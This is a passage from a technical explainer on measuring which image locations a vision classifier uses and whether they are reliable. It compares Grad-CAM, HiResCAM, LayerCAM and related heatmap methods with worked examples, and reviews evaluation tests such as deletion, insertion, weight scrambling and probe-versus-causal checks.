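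They tested ResNet-50 at 17 points, after the first layers and after each of the 16 blocks. In a separate test for each point, they selected every location with at least a quarter of its tile on the cue and swapped in the copy's feature vectors there.

Let h_i and h′_i be the feature vectors at location i with and without the cue, and let M be the set of the cue's locations. Locality is the share of the difference between the two runs that is still at those locations:

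L = Σ_{i∈M} ‖h_i − h′_i‖ / Σ_i ‖h_i − h′_i‖

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector and the lower sum runs over the whole grid. Withdrawability is the share of the cue's effect that the swap undoes:

W = [z(original) − z(after the swap)] / [z(original) − z(copy)]

where z is the logit of the class that the network predicts for the original photograph. If W is 1, swapping the vectors at the cue's locations has the same effect as removing the cue from the image. If W is 0, the swap does nothing.

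Suppose the logit is 9 for the original and 5 for the copy, so the cue adds 4 points. The table shows how the two measures could change.

| Layer | Difference at the cue's locations | Difference elsewhere | Locality | Logit after the swap | Withdrawability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 90 | 10 | 0.9 | 5.2 | 0.95 |
| Middle | 40 | 60 | 0.4 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| Late | 30 | 70 | 0.3 | 8.6 | 0.1 |

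In the middle layer, most of the difference has already spread to other locations, but the swap still removes most of the effect. In the late layer, the swap removes almost none of the effect.

Wang and Lu found that in ResNet-50, locality fell first in 84.7% of the Waterbirds pairs and 79.6% of the UrbanCars pairs in which both measures fell. Local swaps then largely stopped working at a median of 0.61 of the network's depth for Waterbirds and 0.66 for UrbanCars, around the eleventh or twelfth of the 17 points, where the grid still has 14 × 14 locations. Wang and Lu call this stage evidence lock-in. It begins when withdrawability drops to 0.2 or less and stays there for at least three points in a row. This happened in 90.8% of the Waterbirds pairs and 86.2% of the UrbanCars pairs.

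The finding that locality falls first is weaker than the percentages suggest, because locality counts as fallen once it reaches half its starting value, while withdrawability has to drop to a fifth. Locality would therefore fall first even if the two measures followed the same curve. Wang and Lu tried thresholds between 0.1 and 0.3 for withdrawability and the order hardly changed, but a fair comparison would use one half for both.

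The loss of withdrawability itself has better support. Wang and Lu tested whether it occurs because the cue's effect spreads to neighbouring locations as receptive fields grow, leaving the selected region too small. They enlarged the region by one, two and four rings of locations, and in another test by the full theoretical receptive field, always leaving at least a tenth of the grid untouched. Lock-in came later with larger regions but remained common. They also made a second set of copies with randomly chosen backgrounds. Across 2,312 pairs, the depth of lock-in under the two kinds of copy had a rank correlation of 0.79, so it doesn't depend mainly on which background replaces the original.

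ResNet-50 averages its last feature map before a linear head, so withdrawability at that point is exactly the share of the cue's effect that the cue's own locations contribute. If it is still below 0.2 there, the locations on the bird must contribute more than 80% of the background's effect on the logit. This is surprising because the background usually fills most of the grid, and it is hard to reconcile with Karjauv's finding that the background barely affects which class the object's locations favour. Training on Waterbirds may be the cause, since combining bird and background helps a network on that dataset, but the result needs an independent replication.

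Wang and Lu used these measurements to build a repair method, Evidence Reset. For each image, a small added network chooses a layer before lock-in, and another rebuilds the feature vectors at the cue's locations from their surroundings. The classifier stays unchanged. Averaged over ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 75.8% to 93.8%, compared with 91.4% when the repair always used the best single layer. The method needs a mask marking the cue, even for new images.

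### Low scores in deep layers

A network can use part of an image even when the corresponding location in a deep layer has low importance. Suppose a photograph shows a land bird in front of a lake. Removing the lake from the photograph lowers the "water bird" logit by 4 points, while swapping the vectors at the lake's locations in a late layer lowers it by 0.4. An importance map for that layer would leave the lake almost blank, and an analyst could easily conclude that the network had ignored it. The map would correctly show that later layers hardly use those vectors, but earlier layers have already carried most of the lake's effect to other locations.

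High scores can mislead in the same way. In this example, the remaining 3.6 points reach the output through the locations on the bird. Those locations would look important, and if their vectors favoured "water bird", they would look unreliable too. The analyst might then look for something misleading in the bird's beak or feathers, even though the lake was the cause.

It isn't clear how often this happens with single locations. In Waterbirds, the cue is the whole background, so the result concerns large regions more than single locations. The extra object in UrbanCars is closer to a single location, though it can still cover several. Wang and Lu report that lock-in at the start of the network, before any useful swap was possible, was more frequent for small, localised cues. This early lock-in occurred in only 6.3% of all pairs across their datasets and networks, but the finding suggests that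 the problem isn't limited to large regions.

To find out whether the network used some part of a photograph, an analyst should therefore alter the photograph itself or an early layer, where receptive fields are still small. A swap in a deep layer shows instead which feature vectors the remaining layers use. Importance is easier to tie to a place in early layers, but reliability is harder to measure there because the feature vectors seldom give clear evidence for one class. BagNets avoid this conflict because their receptive fields stay small through the last layer, though they lose some accuracy.

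## How do location scores differ from saliency and attribution maps?

Location scores, saliency maps and attribution maps are easy to confuse because all three are usually shown as colours over a photograph. They can differ in what they score (a feature vector or a pixel), which class they concern, how many numbers they give each place, whether the analyst altered anything to obtain them, and whether the picture keeps the size and sign of the scores. At the last feature map of a network like ResNet-50, several popular heatmaps start from the same numbers as the local logits and differ mostly in how researchers turn those numbers into a picture.

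### Saliency from the input gradient

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, scored individual pixels. They began with a classifier whose score is just a weighted sum of the pixel values:

S_c(I) = w_c · I + b_c

The size of a pixel's weight shows how strongly the score reacts to that pixel. A convolutional network isn't linear, but close to a given image I₀ its logit is approximately

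S_c(I) ≈ w · I + b, where w = ∂S_c/∂I at I₀

One backward pass gives w, which has an entry for each colour at each pixel. The saliency of a pixel is the largest absolute value among its three entries:

M(x, y) = max over colours of |w(x, y, colour)|

A saliency map measures how sensitive the logit is to each pixel, which is different from how much each pixel contributes to it. Suppose the logit is 3p + q, with pixel values p = 0 and q = 5. The saliencies are 3 for p and 1 for q, although q supplies the whole logit. Taking the absolute value also removes the sign, so a pixel that would raise the logit by getting brighter looks the same as one that would lower it. The sign would be hard to use anyway, because a brighter pixel isn't necessarily more like a cat.

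Simonyan and colleagues computed their maps from the logit of the class the network predicted. In a related experiment, they generated images typical of a class and avoided using probabilities because a class's probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall. Ignoring the other classes makes sense for that purpose, but reliability depends on their scores. An input-gradient map therefore roughly measures the importance of pixels but doesn't measure reliability.

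### Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and LayerCAM

Taking the gradient with respect to a feature map gives scores for locations instead of pixels. Let F_ik be the value of channel k at location i, let G_ik = ∂S_c/∂F_ik be its gradient, and let N be the number of locations. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, averaged each channel's gradient over the grid and used the average as the channel's weight:

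α_k = (1/N) Σ_i G_ik

Grad-CAM_i = ReLU(Σ_k α_k F_ik)

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, left out the averaging, so that every value keeps its own gradient:

HiResCAM_i = Σ_k G_ik F_ik

These are the scores that Cai identified as the Shapley values of a linear approximation to the later layers. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, in *LayerCAM*, also kept the separate gradients but discarded the negative ones:

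LayerCAM_i = ReLU(Σ_k ReLU(G_ik) F_ik)

The table applies the three formulas to a feature map with one channel and two locations.

| Activations | Gradients | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM | LayerCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | +2 and −2 | 0 and 0 | +2 and −2 | +2 and 0 |
| 1 and 1 | +4 and 0 | 2 and 2 | 4 and 0 | 4 and 0 |

In the first row, the logit could be 2a − 2b, where a and b are the two activations. The gradients average to zero, so the Grad-CAM map is blank, even though setting either activation to zero would change the logit by two points. In the second row, the logit could be 4a. Grad-CAM then gives both locations the same score, even though the second has no effect on the logit.

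Rao, Böhle and Schiele, in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, produced this second error on purpose. They arranged four photographs in a grid, with two of the same class in opposite corners, and gave each photograph its own classification head so that the others couldn't influence its scores. Grad-CAM's map for the class of the top left photograph also highlighted the bottom right one, while LayerCAM's map did not. The error can be serious in practice. In chest scans shown by Draelos and Carin, a network detected lung abnormalities. The HiResCAM maps highlight the lungs, while the Grad-CAM maps suggest that the network relied on the heart and the body wall.

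When the last feature map feeds directly into a single linear layer, HiResCAM's score for each location is exactly that location's contribution to the logit. This is because the logit is a sum of terms w_ik F_ik and a constant, so the gradient G_ik equals the weight w_ik. Draelos and Carin do not prove a comparable result for earlier layers or for heads with several layers. In those cases, the gradient can completely miss the effect of removing a location, for instance when either of two locations is enough for the prediction.

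Another problem is that LayerCAM ignores channels with negative gradients, so it can give a positive score to a location that, on balance, counts against the class. Suppose a location has two channels, both with an activation of 1, and their gradients are +2 and −3. HiResCAM gives the location −1, while LayerCAM gives it +2. Cai argues that LayerCAM and some related methods reflect a confusion between finding an object and explaining a decision. In one of Cai's examples, a map is made for "yellow lady's slipper", an orchid, in a photograph of a cat and a dog. The network gives this class the lowest probability of all, so a good map shouldn't focus on either animal.

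Jiang and colleagues designed LayerCAM for finding objects, and wanted maps from earlier layers because their finer grids show more detail. Grad-CAM works poorly in those layers because it gives each channel a single weight. A channel in an early layer might respond to edges throughout a photograph, and one weight can't separate the edges of a cat from those of the wall behind it. Qiu, Jin and Zhang compared the methods at three pooling layers of VGG-16 in *Empowering CAM-Based Methods with Capability to Generate Fine-Grained and High-Faithfulness Explanations* (2023). They kept the highest-scoring half of the pixels, blurred the rest and measured the average percentage drop in the class's probability, so lower figures are better.

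| Layer | Grid | Grad-CAM | Score-CAM | LayerCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth pooling layer | 14 × 14 | 44.5 | 32.6 | 24.3 |
| Third | 28 × 28 | 72.9 | 51.2 | 27.3 |
| Second | 56 × 56 | 83.8 | 57.1 | 30.8 |

LayerCAM gets only slightly worse in earlier layers, while Grad-CAM becomes almost useless. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found a similar contrast when they used the maps to outline objects in *Rethinking Class Activation Maps for Segmentation*. Adding up the maps from all five stages of VGG-16 raised LayerCAM's average overlap with the true outlines from 26.1% to 30.8%, but lowered Grad-CAM's from 25.3% to 21.6%. These results favor LayerCAM for locating objects in detail, but its scores are unsuitable for scoring reliability because they contain no negative evidence.

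### Where the formulas agree

Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same result in networks with average pooling and a linear head. The logit of such a network is

S_c = (1/N) Σ_i Σ_k w_k^c F_ik + b_c

so the gradient G_ik equals w_k^c / N at every location. Averaging N equal gradients changes nothing, and α_k is w_k^c / N as well. Before any clipping,

Grad-CAM_i = HiResCAM_i = (1/N) Σ_k w_k^c F_ik = CAM_i / N

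Selvaraju and colleagues proved this relation for Grad-CAM, and Draelos and Carin proved it for HiResCAM. Apart from the bias, the result also equals the local logit divided by N. HiResCAM therefore has no advantage over Grad-CAM in ResNet-50's last feature map, where both give each location's exact share of the logit. LayerCAM doesn't reduce to CAM even here, because it drops channels with negative weights.

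### Clipping, rescaling and enlarging

Most heatmap software then sets negative scores to zero, rescales the rest to a range from 0 to 1, and enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph. The first two steps remove information that reliability and importance depend on.

The table uses the earlier example of a cat photograph with four locations. Its second column gives each location's share of the margin between cat and dog. The other columns show three common ways to prepare such scores for display, all of which end by rescaling them to the range from 0 to 1.

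| Location | Share of the margin | Negative values clipped | Nothing clipped | Absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | +0.25 | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| C | −1.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |

After clipping, C looks the same as D, although C is strong evidence for the wrong class and D has no effect on the margin. With absolute values, C looks almost as helpful as A. Stretching the scores without clipping keeps their order, but D's zero becomes 0.45. A reader then can't tell support from opposition unless the colour scale marks the original zero.

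Selvaraju and colleagues clip negative scores to zero because they want to show only what supports the chosen class, and they expect negative regions to belong to other objects. Clipping also reduced the localisation error on ImageNet, which is the share of images that lacked a correct class or a good enough box, from 75.0% to 59.7%. Taking the absolute value of every gradient reduced the error slightly further, to 58.2%, although it discards whether each effect is positive or negative. A method can therefore do better on a localisation test while discarding information that a reliability score needs.

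The practice continues for the same reason. *DEX-AR* (2026), which explains the outputs of models that handle both images and text, reports that removing negative gradients increased the overlap between map and object from 24.5% to 33.1% in LLaVA, but the gain was at most two points in the other two models. Draelos and Carin likewise found that Grad-CAM outlined objects slightly better than HiResCAM, with an overlap of 31.8% compared with 29.1% in a version of ResNet-34, even though HiResCAM was exact for that network. They suggest that averaging the gradients spreads the highlight over more of the object than the network used.

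Luque-Cerpa, Polgreen and colleagues (2025), in *Metric-Guided Synthesis for Class Activation Mapping*, use a program to search for the channel weights that do best on whatever measure the user picks. For a chest X-ray of a patient with COVID, they optimised the formula for these weights to match a mask of the correct region, and the resulting map matched the mask better than older methods' maps did. But a formula optimised this way is a poor tool for checking whether the network used that region. They acknowledge that such measures assume it did.

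The lost negative scores are easy to recover. Selvaraju and colleagues also draw counterfactual maps by reversing the sign of the gradients before clipping. These maps highlight regions whose removal would make the network more confident in the class. An ordinary map and a counterfactual map together contain every signed score, as long as the analyst doesn't rescale them separately.

Rescaled maps, such as ReciproCAM's, can't be compared between images. Rescaling can also hide a large drop in a class's probability. In one adversarial example, Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a cat and a boxer dog until VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 99.99%. The probability of "boxer" fell from 40% to about 10^−20, yet the Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still highlighted the dog. They present this as evidence that Grad-CAM is robust, but it also means that a clear highlight on the dog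 doesn't show that "boxer" is among the model's likely classes.

Enlarging the grid of location scores to the size of the image adds apparent detail that the scores don't have. Stretching a 7 × 7 map over a 224 × 224 pixel photograph turns 49 numbers into 50,176. The usual method, bilinear interpolation, gives each pixel a weighted average of the nearest scores. Halfway between a score of 1 and a score of 0, the picture shows 0.5, although no feature vector has that score. If the scores are signed, the interpolated values pass through zero between a strongly supporting location and a strongly opposing one, so the area around that point looks neutral. An analyst can avoid these problems by keeping the original grid of numbers and using the picture only as an illustration.

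### One class or several

Heatmaps usually explain the predicted class, so on a misclassified image they show support for the wrong class. For such images, Selvaraju and colleagues sensibly draw one map for the predicted class and another for the correct one, which is close to measuring reliability.

Maps of the predicted class can also reveal problems that a reliability score might miss. Selvaraju and colleagues trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses using photographs from an image search. The model reached only 82% accuracy on new images, and the maps showed that it relied on faces and hairstyles. In the training photographs, 93% of the nurses were women and 78% of the doctors were men. After they balanced the data, accuracy rose to 90%. Hairstyle would have predicted the correct class in most of the original photographs, so its locations would have looked reliable.

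Even an unclipped map for the correct class can have misleading signs, because adding the same amount to every class's map doesn't change the probabilities. *Beyond Softmax* (Oh and Noh, 2025) shows that such a shift can make apparent evidence for a class look like evidence against it. Suppose a channel that responds to pointed ears has a weight of 3 for cat and 1 for dog. Subtracting 4 from its weight for every class gives −1 and −3. The ears now seem to count against "cat", and clipping would remove them from the map. The difference between the two weights is still 2, so a map of the margin between cat and dog doesn't change.

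This is probably a smaller problem in trained networks than in the example. With the usual loss and ordinary gradient descent, the updates to a channel's weights sum to zero across classes, so training doesn't create a large common shift.

Oh and Noh attach a second head to the network and train it to make a separate yes-or-no decision for each class. They take the maps from this head and the predictions from the original one. When they kept only the highlighted parts of bird photographs, ResNet-50's average drop in confidence was 13.9% with their maps and 44.2% with ordinary CAM. This is a large improvement, but their maps explain the second head, which didn't make the prediction. Oh and Noh also clip negative weights at the end, so the maps show no evidence against a class. Mapping the margin in the original head is simpler and reflects the decision more directly.

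### How much the approaches overlap

A signed, unclipped map of the margin between the correct class and its strongest rival provides much of the same information as importance and reliability scores. With average pooling and a linear head, each location's value in the map is its share of the margin, which gives the location's effect. Multiplying that share by the number of locations gives the local evidence, which is the margin that the location's feature vector would produce alone.

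The two scores are more useful at earlier layers, where a location's effect is no longer proportional to its own evidence. At these layers, an attribution map gives a score near zero both to a bare wall and to a location that still resembles the correct class after its cue has spread elsewhere. A separate reading of the feature vector, such as a probe or the arrows of Li and colleagues, can distinguish these two cases.

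Attribution methods can also score locations instead of pixels. Rao and colleagues point out that one can treat the first part of a network as fixed preprocessing and apply any attribution method to the resulting feature map. They tested this with VGG-11 and ResNet-18 on grids of four photographs. Integrated gradients and gradient-times-input gave noisy results on pixels, but at the last feature map they located the correct photograph about as well as Grad-CAM. Differences between methods are therefore often due more to the choice of layer than to the formula.

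Rao and colleagues also blurred the pixel scores from integrated gradients over a wide area. In VGG-11, this made them slightly better than Grad-CAM at finding the correct photograph. The two methods became more likely to succeed and fail on the same images, with the rank correlation between their results rising from 0.34 to 0.80. Individual pixel scores can be too noisy to interpret even when their totals over larger regions agree fairly well with location scores.

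Some heatmap methods also intervene on locations. ReciproCAM keeps one location at a time, and Rao and colleagues slide a 5 × 5 window over the feature map and remove the locations under it. Score-CAM instead masks the photograph, and Ablation-CAM sets a whole channel to zero across the grid, so neither directly tests the effect of a single location, although both produce heatmaps.

In the table below, "optional" means that the analyst can choose any class, including the correct one. The sign column describes the scores after any clipping the method requires, but before any other clipping.

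| Method | Unit scored | Signed | Intervention | Use of the true label | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-gradient saliency | Pixel | No | No | Optional | Input |
| CAM | Location | Yes | No | Optional | Last feature map, with average pooling and a linear head |
| Grad-CAM | Location, with one weight per channel | No, clipped | No | Optional | Any, but poor in early layers |
| HiResCAM | Location | Yes | No | Optional | Any, but exact only before a single linear layer |
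| LayerCAM | Location | No | No | Optional | Any, including early layers |
| Score-CAM | Location, with one weight per channel | No, clipped | Yes, on the photograph | Optional | Usually the last feature map |
| ReciproCAM | Location | No | Yes, keeps one location | Optional | Any, but usually late |
| Information bottleneck | Location | No | Yes, adds noise | Optional | Middle and late layers |
| Integrated gradients on a feature map | Location | Yes | Gradients on a path of altered maps | Optional | Any |
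| Local logits | Location | Yes, as differences between classes | No | Needed for reliability | Last feature map, with average pooling and a linear head |
| Replacing feature vectors | Location or group | Yes | Yes | Needed for reliability | Any |
| Fitted scores of Li and colleagues | Location | Importance no, class direction yes | No | Needed for reliability | Any convolutional layer |

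## How can one tell whether a location score is right?

Different methods often give very different maps for the same photograph. Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024), in *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, computed maps for 1,000 ImageNet photographs with several methods. The average correlation between methods was 0.48 for ResNet-50 and 0.22 for ConvNeXt-Tiny. Some of this disagreement is legitimate because the methods measure different things, but some of the scores are probably poor. Nobody knows the correct scores for a trained network, so researchers test for consequences that correct scores would have.

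### Deletion and insertion

The most common test changes locations in order of their scores. In deletion, the analyst replaces the feature vectors with a baseline one location at a time, from the highest score to the lowest, until the whole map holds the baseline. After each replacement, the analyst runs the later layers and records the logit of the true class. If the scores are good, the logit falls early and the area under the logit curve is small. Insertion starts from the baseline map and restores the original vectors in the same order, so good scores give a large area. Every ranking starts and ends with the same two maps, so an area means little without a comparison, such as the area for a random ranking.

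This test rewards support for the true class, which isn't the same as importance. In the earlier example with four locations, A contributed +1.5 to the margin of cat over dog, B +0.25, C −1.25 and D nothing. The table shows the margin, which starts at 0.5, as an analyst removes the locations in two orders.

| Ranking | After one removal | After two | After three | After four | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
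| By importance: A, C, B, D | −1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | −0.19 |
| By support for cat: A, B, D, C | −1 | −1.25 | −1.25 | 0 | −0.88 |

The ranking by importance is exactly right, but it does worse on the test because removing C raises the margin. A better test for an unsigned importance score is to replace locations separately, or in small groups, and compare the size of each change with the score.

Deletion tests also favour scores computed from the same kind of change. If a location's score is the drop in the logit when zeros replace its feature vector, and the test also uses zeros, the first step of the test always produces the largest possible drop. ReciproCAM has the same advantage in an insertion test, because it scores each location by restoring it alone. With average pooling and a linear head, ranking locations by their shares of the logit is optimal at every step, so the test can't be used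 to detect faults in that ranking.

At earlier layers, the guarantee covers only the first deletion. Suppose the output is min(1, a + b) + 0.3c, where a, b and c are the values at three locations and all equal 1. Removing each location on its own gives scores of 0, 0 and 0.3. Deleting the highest-scoring location, c, first and then a and b takes the output from 1.3 to 1.0, 1.0 and 0. Deleting a, then b, then c gives 1.3, 0.3 and 0, which has a lower average. The removal scores therefore produce the largest drop at the first step but not the lowest average output. Computing the scores with one baseline and testing them with another makes the comparison fairer.

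### Distribution shift

Most published deletion tests black out pixels instead of replacing feature vectors. Nieradzik and colleagues (International Journal of Computer Vision, 2025) found that the results can be badly distorted. They tested 14 methods and two fake maps, one of random numbers and one from an edge detector, on five convolutional networks for each of three datasets. The random map should rank last in all 15 combinations.

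| Test | Random map came last | Grad-CAM | ReciproCAM | Random map | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 2 of 15 | 0.310 | 0.273 | 0.302 | Lower |
| Insertion into a black image | 11 of 15 | 0.694 | 0.708 | 0.302 | Higher |
| Insertion into a blurred image | 12 of 15 | 0.786 | 0.794 | 0.528 | Higher |
| Their replacement test | 15 of 15 | 0.477 | 0.495 | 0.281 | Higher |

On average, the random map beat Grad-CAM at deletion. Nieradzik and colleagues explain this by distribution shift: the network never saw partly blacked-out photographs in training, and it may treat a black area as another object. The class probability moved in the expected direction in only 65% of the deletion steps. (Some of the reversals could be legitimate, because removing evidence for a rival class should raise the probability.)

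Their replacement test makes much smaller changes. It starts with an adversarial attack that raises or lowers every pixel value by one brightness level:

x* = x + ε · sign(∂L/∂x), with ε = 1/255

where L is the classification loss. This is usually enough to change the prediction. The test then undoes the attack pixel by pixel, starting with the highest-scoring pixels, and a good map restores the original probability quickly. The probability moved in the expected direction in 97% of steps. The rankings of methods also agreed better across the 15 combinations, with an average rank correlation of 0.47, compared with 0.24 for deletion.

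However, the new test has its own favourites. To a first approximation, undoing the attack at pixel p lowers the loss by

ε · |∂L/∂x_p|

so the best order is by the size of the gradient, which is what an input-gradient map shows. The two highest-scoring methods were indeed SmoothGrad, which averages input gradients over noisy copies of the image, and the plain input gradient. The test is therefore good at exposing poor maps, but it can't fairly compare gradient methods with other kinds.

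Deleting locations in feature space avoids black pixels, but it can still give the later layers inputs they don't normally receive. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that common interventions often push internal representations away from those the model normally produces. Some of these shifts are harmless because they don't affect the later layers. Others activate pathways that ordinary inputs don't use, and the resulting change in output can seem to confirm a false hypothesis. As with single replacements, a comparison with randomly chosen locations can help detect this problem.

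### Tests with a known answer

Rao and colleagues designed some of their grids of four photographs so that parts of the grid can't affect a given output. They used only ImageNet photographs that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence, and measured how much of a map's positive attribution fell in the correct cell:

L_i = (positive attribution inside cell i) / (positive attribution in the whole grid)

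A perfect map scores 1, and a map that spreads its attribution evenly scores 0.25. The three designs differ in how much the other photographs can influence the class score.

| Design | Convolutional layers | Head | Influence of the other photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GridPG | Process the whole grid | One for the whole grid | Unrestricted |
| DiPart | Process the whole grid | One per photograph | Only through receptive fields that cross a border |
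| DiFull | Process each photograph separately | One per photograph | None |

In GridPG, attribution outside the correct cell may still be accurate. If two cells show different breeds of dog, the network may find some evidence for one breed in the photograph of the other. In DiFull, any attribution outside the correct cell is an error.

Rao and colleagues made 2,000 maps per method for each design, using VGG-11 and ResNet-18, and applied every method to the input pixels, a middle layer and the last convolutional layer. In GridPG, gradient-based methods did poorly at the input, where positive attribution was almost as likely to fall outside the correct cell as inside it, but they improved in later layers. In DiFull, the same methods were nearly perfect at every layer. This isn't much of an achievement, because the gradient for a disconnected photograph is zero however good or bad the scores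 are elsewhere.

Grad-CAM and other methods that give each channel a single weight also improved with depth. But at the last layer they did worse in DiFull than in GridPG, because they credited the second photograph of the same class too, as in the earlier Grad-CAM example. Sliding a window over the grid and removing what lies under it worked well in DiFull at every layer, but was slightly less accurate in later layers, where a window of 5 × 5 locations covers more of the grid and more often crosses a border. Any score computed by replacing blocks of locations has this problem. RISE, which removes random parts of the input, did poorly at every layer, because regions outside the correct cell get credit when they share a mask with regions inside it.

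DiFull can only prove that a score is wrong. As Rao and colleagues acknowledge, nobody knows which parts of the correct photograph the network used, so a map that colours the whole cell evenly gets a perfect DiFull score. The measure also ignores negative attribution, so it can't test whether a method identifies evidence against a class.

### Scrambling the weights

A score can't describe what the network learned if it stays the same when the trained weights are replaced with random ones. Adebayo and colleagues introduced this test in 2018. The replacement usually starts at the head and works back towards the input.

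In *SVD-Fusion CAM*, Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) ran this test on an EfficientNet-B1 that identifies brain tumour types in MRI scans with 97.9% accuracy. The table shows the average absolute rank correlation between the original map and the new one, across 60 scans and five sets of random weights. The last column, from a separate test on 859 scans, gives the share in which the map's highest point fell on the tumour.

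| Method | Only the head scrambled | Down to a middle block | Down to an early block | Highest point on the tumour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eigen-CAM | 1.000 | 0.539 | 0.387 | 12.2% |
| LayerCAM | 0.920 | 0.553 | 0.575 | 30.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.330 | 0.278 | 0.302 | 19.9% |
| HiResCAM | 0.265 | 0.276 | 0.304 | 25.4% |

Eigen-CAM maps the main pattern of variation in the activations without using the head, so scrambling the head can't change the map, and the correlation has to be 1.000. LayerCAM uses the head but keeps only positive gradients. With a random head, about half of the channels should have positive gradients, and adding up hundreds of them gives roughly a map of overall activation. The trained head probably gives much the same map, which would explain the correlation of 0.920.

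LayerCAM found the tumour more often than the other older methods in the comparison, but this is weak evidence that it explains the classification. A network with a random head can't classify, but its LayerCAM map would be nearly the same and would presumably find tumours almost as often. The good localisation shows that the network's features respond strongly to tumours, not that those locations favour the predicted class. The deletion and insertion tests support this, since LayerCAM did slightly worse than Grad-CAM on both despite finding tumours more often.

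Eigen-CAM and LayerCAM maps do depend on trained features, since both correlations fell to about 0.55 once the scrambling reached the middle of the network. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues therefore go too far when they compare the two methods to edge detectors. They also tested LayerCAM only at the deepest layer, although its inventors designed it to work at earlier layers too.

Passing the test isn't strong evidence for a score either. A HiResCAM map with all its signs reversed would be just as sensitive to the network's weights but wrong about every location. Scores from replacing feature vectors depend on the later layers automatically, because those layers produce the output. The test would be more informative for the fitted scores of Li and colleagues, whose checks did not include it. Their importance weights depend on matching feature vectors between images, so an analyst should scramble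 the network, repeat the fit and see how much the importance weights change.

### Readable evidence and used evidence

The tests so far mostly concern importance. Reliability scores have a different weakness, which is that they may correctly identify class evidence that the network doesn't use. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang compared the information that can be read from a 12-layer vision transformer with the information the model uses. They trained it to count between one and ten black shapes on a plain grid, and it reached 100% accuracy.

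They trained linear probes to predict the count from a single internal vector, which tested what was readable. They also copied vectors between runs on images with different counts and recorded whether the answer changed, to find out what the model used. They checked the pattern on 20 pairs of images.

| Vector | Layers | Accuracy of the probe | Effect of copying the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| At an object | Early | Low | Changes the answer if the copy adds or removes an object |
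| At an object | Middle | Higher, but still weak | Changes the answer, even for an object that is in both images |
| At an object | Final | Above 90% | None |
| Class token | Middle | Above 90% | None until the final layers |

How well the probes could read the count from a vector therefore did not show whether that vector affected the answer. In the middle layers, vectors at the objects affected the answer although the probes could barely read the count from them. In the final layers, the probes could read the count easily, but copying the vectors had no effect.

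The probes had to distinguish ten counts after training on only about 750 examples, each with 768 numbers. Changing an answer from 1 to 2 may require much less information than distinguishing ten counts, so the middle layers may be more readable than the probe results indicate. In the final layers, the vectors at other objects and even in the background also held the count, so replacing one or two may have had no effect because the remaining vectors still supplied it. After the last layer, the head uses only the class token, so the vectors at the objects can't affect the answer.

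Other studies also find that information can be read from a model's activations but have little effect on its behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a model's activations into sparse features and altered different groups of them. Many features that a probe relied on mainly revealed the model's state and did not drive its behaviour. Altering a smaller group, which mattered to both the probe and the model's output, consistently affected both. *Much Easier Said Than Done* reports that removing the units that probes rank as most important reduces performance only slightly, and only in some cases.

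The amount of readable information doesn't predict how much a classifier relies on it either. *Shortcut or Overlap?* (2026) tested classifiers that detect disease from the features of medical image models, and measured how much worse they became after information about age and sex was removed. On a small set of eye photographs, a linear probe explained 34% of the variation in age from the features of a model called DINOv2, and 65% from those of RETFound, a model trained on retinal images. Yet the DINOv2 classifier worsened the most on this set, and the least on a larger set of eye photographs. The difference depended on how closely disease and age were linked in the classifier's training data.

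These findings carry over only partly to convolutional networks. The local logits at ResNet-50's last feature map average to the network's final logits, so the network uses all the class evidence in them. At earlier layers, however, a cue may remain readable at a location that no longer controls the decision. Conversely, Wang and Lu warn that a cue may still affect the decision after being made unreadable to a linear probe.

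The middle-layer result probably applies less well to convolutional networks, because their receptive fields grow gradually. A vector in an early layer can't hold a count of distant objects, although one near the end of the network could.

### Checks for importance

Before relying on importance scores, an analyst should replace the features at a sample of high-scoring, low-scoring and randomly chosen locations with a baseline, and compare the scores with how much the margin changes. If the scores themselves came from replacement, the check should use a different baseline. Fitted scores need this check most, because fitting does not guarantee a causal effect.

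The sample should include groups of neighbouring locations, because locations with low individual scores may substitute for each other. Scores from gradients or from a fit also need the scrambling test. The results of all these checks hold only for the layer where the analyst ran them, because a location that matters in one layer may hardly matter in the next.

### Checks for reliability

If a reliability score is right, then among locations that clearly affect the margin, replacing those with good scores should lower it and replacing those with bad scores should raise it. The test images should include many misclassified ones. In correctly classified images, most influential locations probably support the right class, so a method that rated every location reliable would look accurate.

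Another check is to shuffle the labels among the images and recount the reliable locations. With ten equally common classes, about 10% of locations should favour the shuffled label, and a much larger share should favour the real one.

For scores from a probe, the analyst can check whether the network uses the evidence by removing only the part of the feature vector that the probe uses, then running the later layers. If the margin falls, the network was probably using that evidence. If it doesn't, the network may still be using it, because the same information may survive in another form. In *Shortcut or Overlap?*, removing age from RETFound's features left linear probes at chance level, but a small nonlinear network could still identify patients aged 60 or older almost as well as before (0.72 both times, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

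None of these checks can distinguish a sensible cue from one that merely occurs with the class. Telling them apart requires images in which the cue no longer predicts the label. *Shortcut or Overlap?* compared patients who had a disease with healthy patients of similar age and, where necessary, the same sex. Before this matching, removing information about age and sex made the classifiers worse in all 12 combinations of model, dataset and disease. Among the matched patients, the loss was no larger than the test's margin of error, which suggests that the classifiers had used age and sex as shortcuts. For a car classifier whose reliable locations often fall on the road, the equivalent test would use roads with and without cars, and cars on and off roads.
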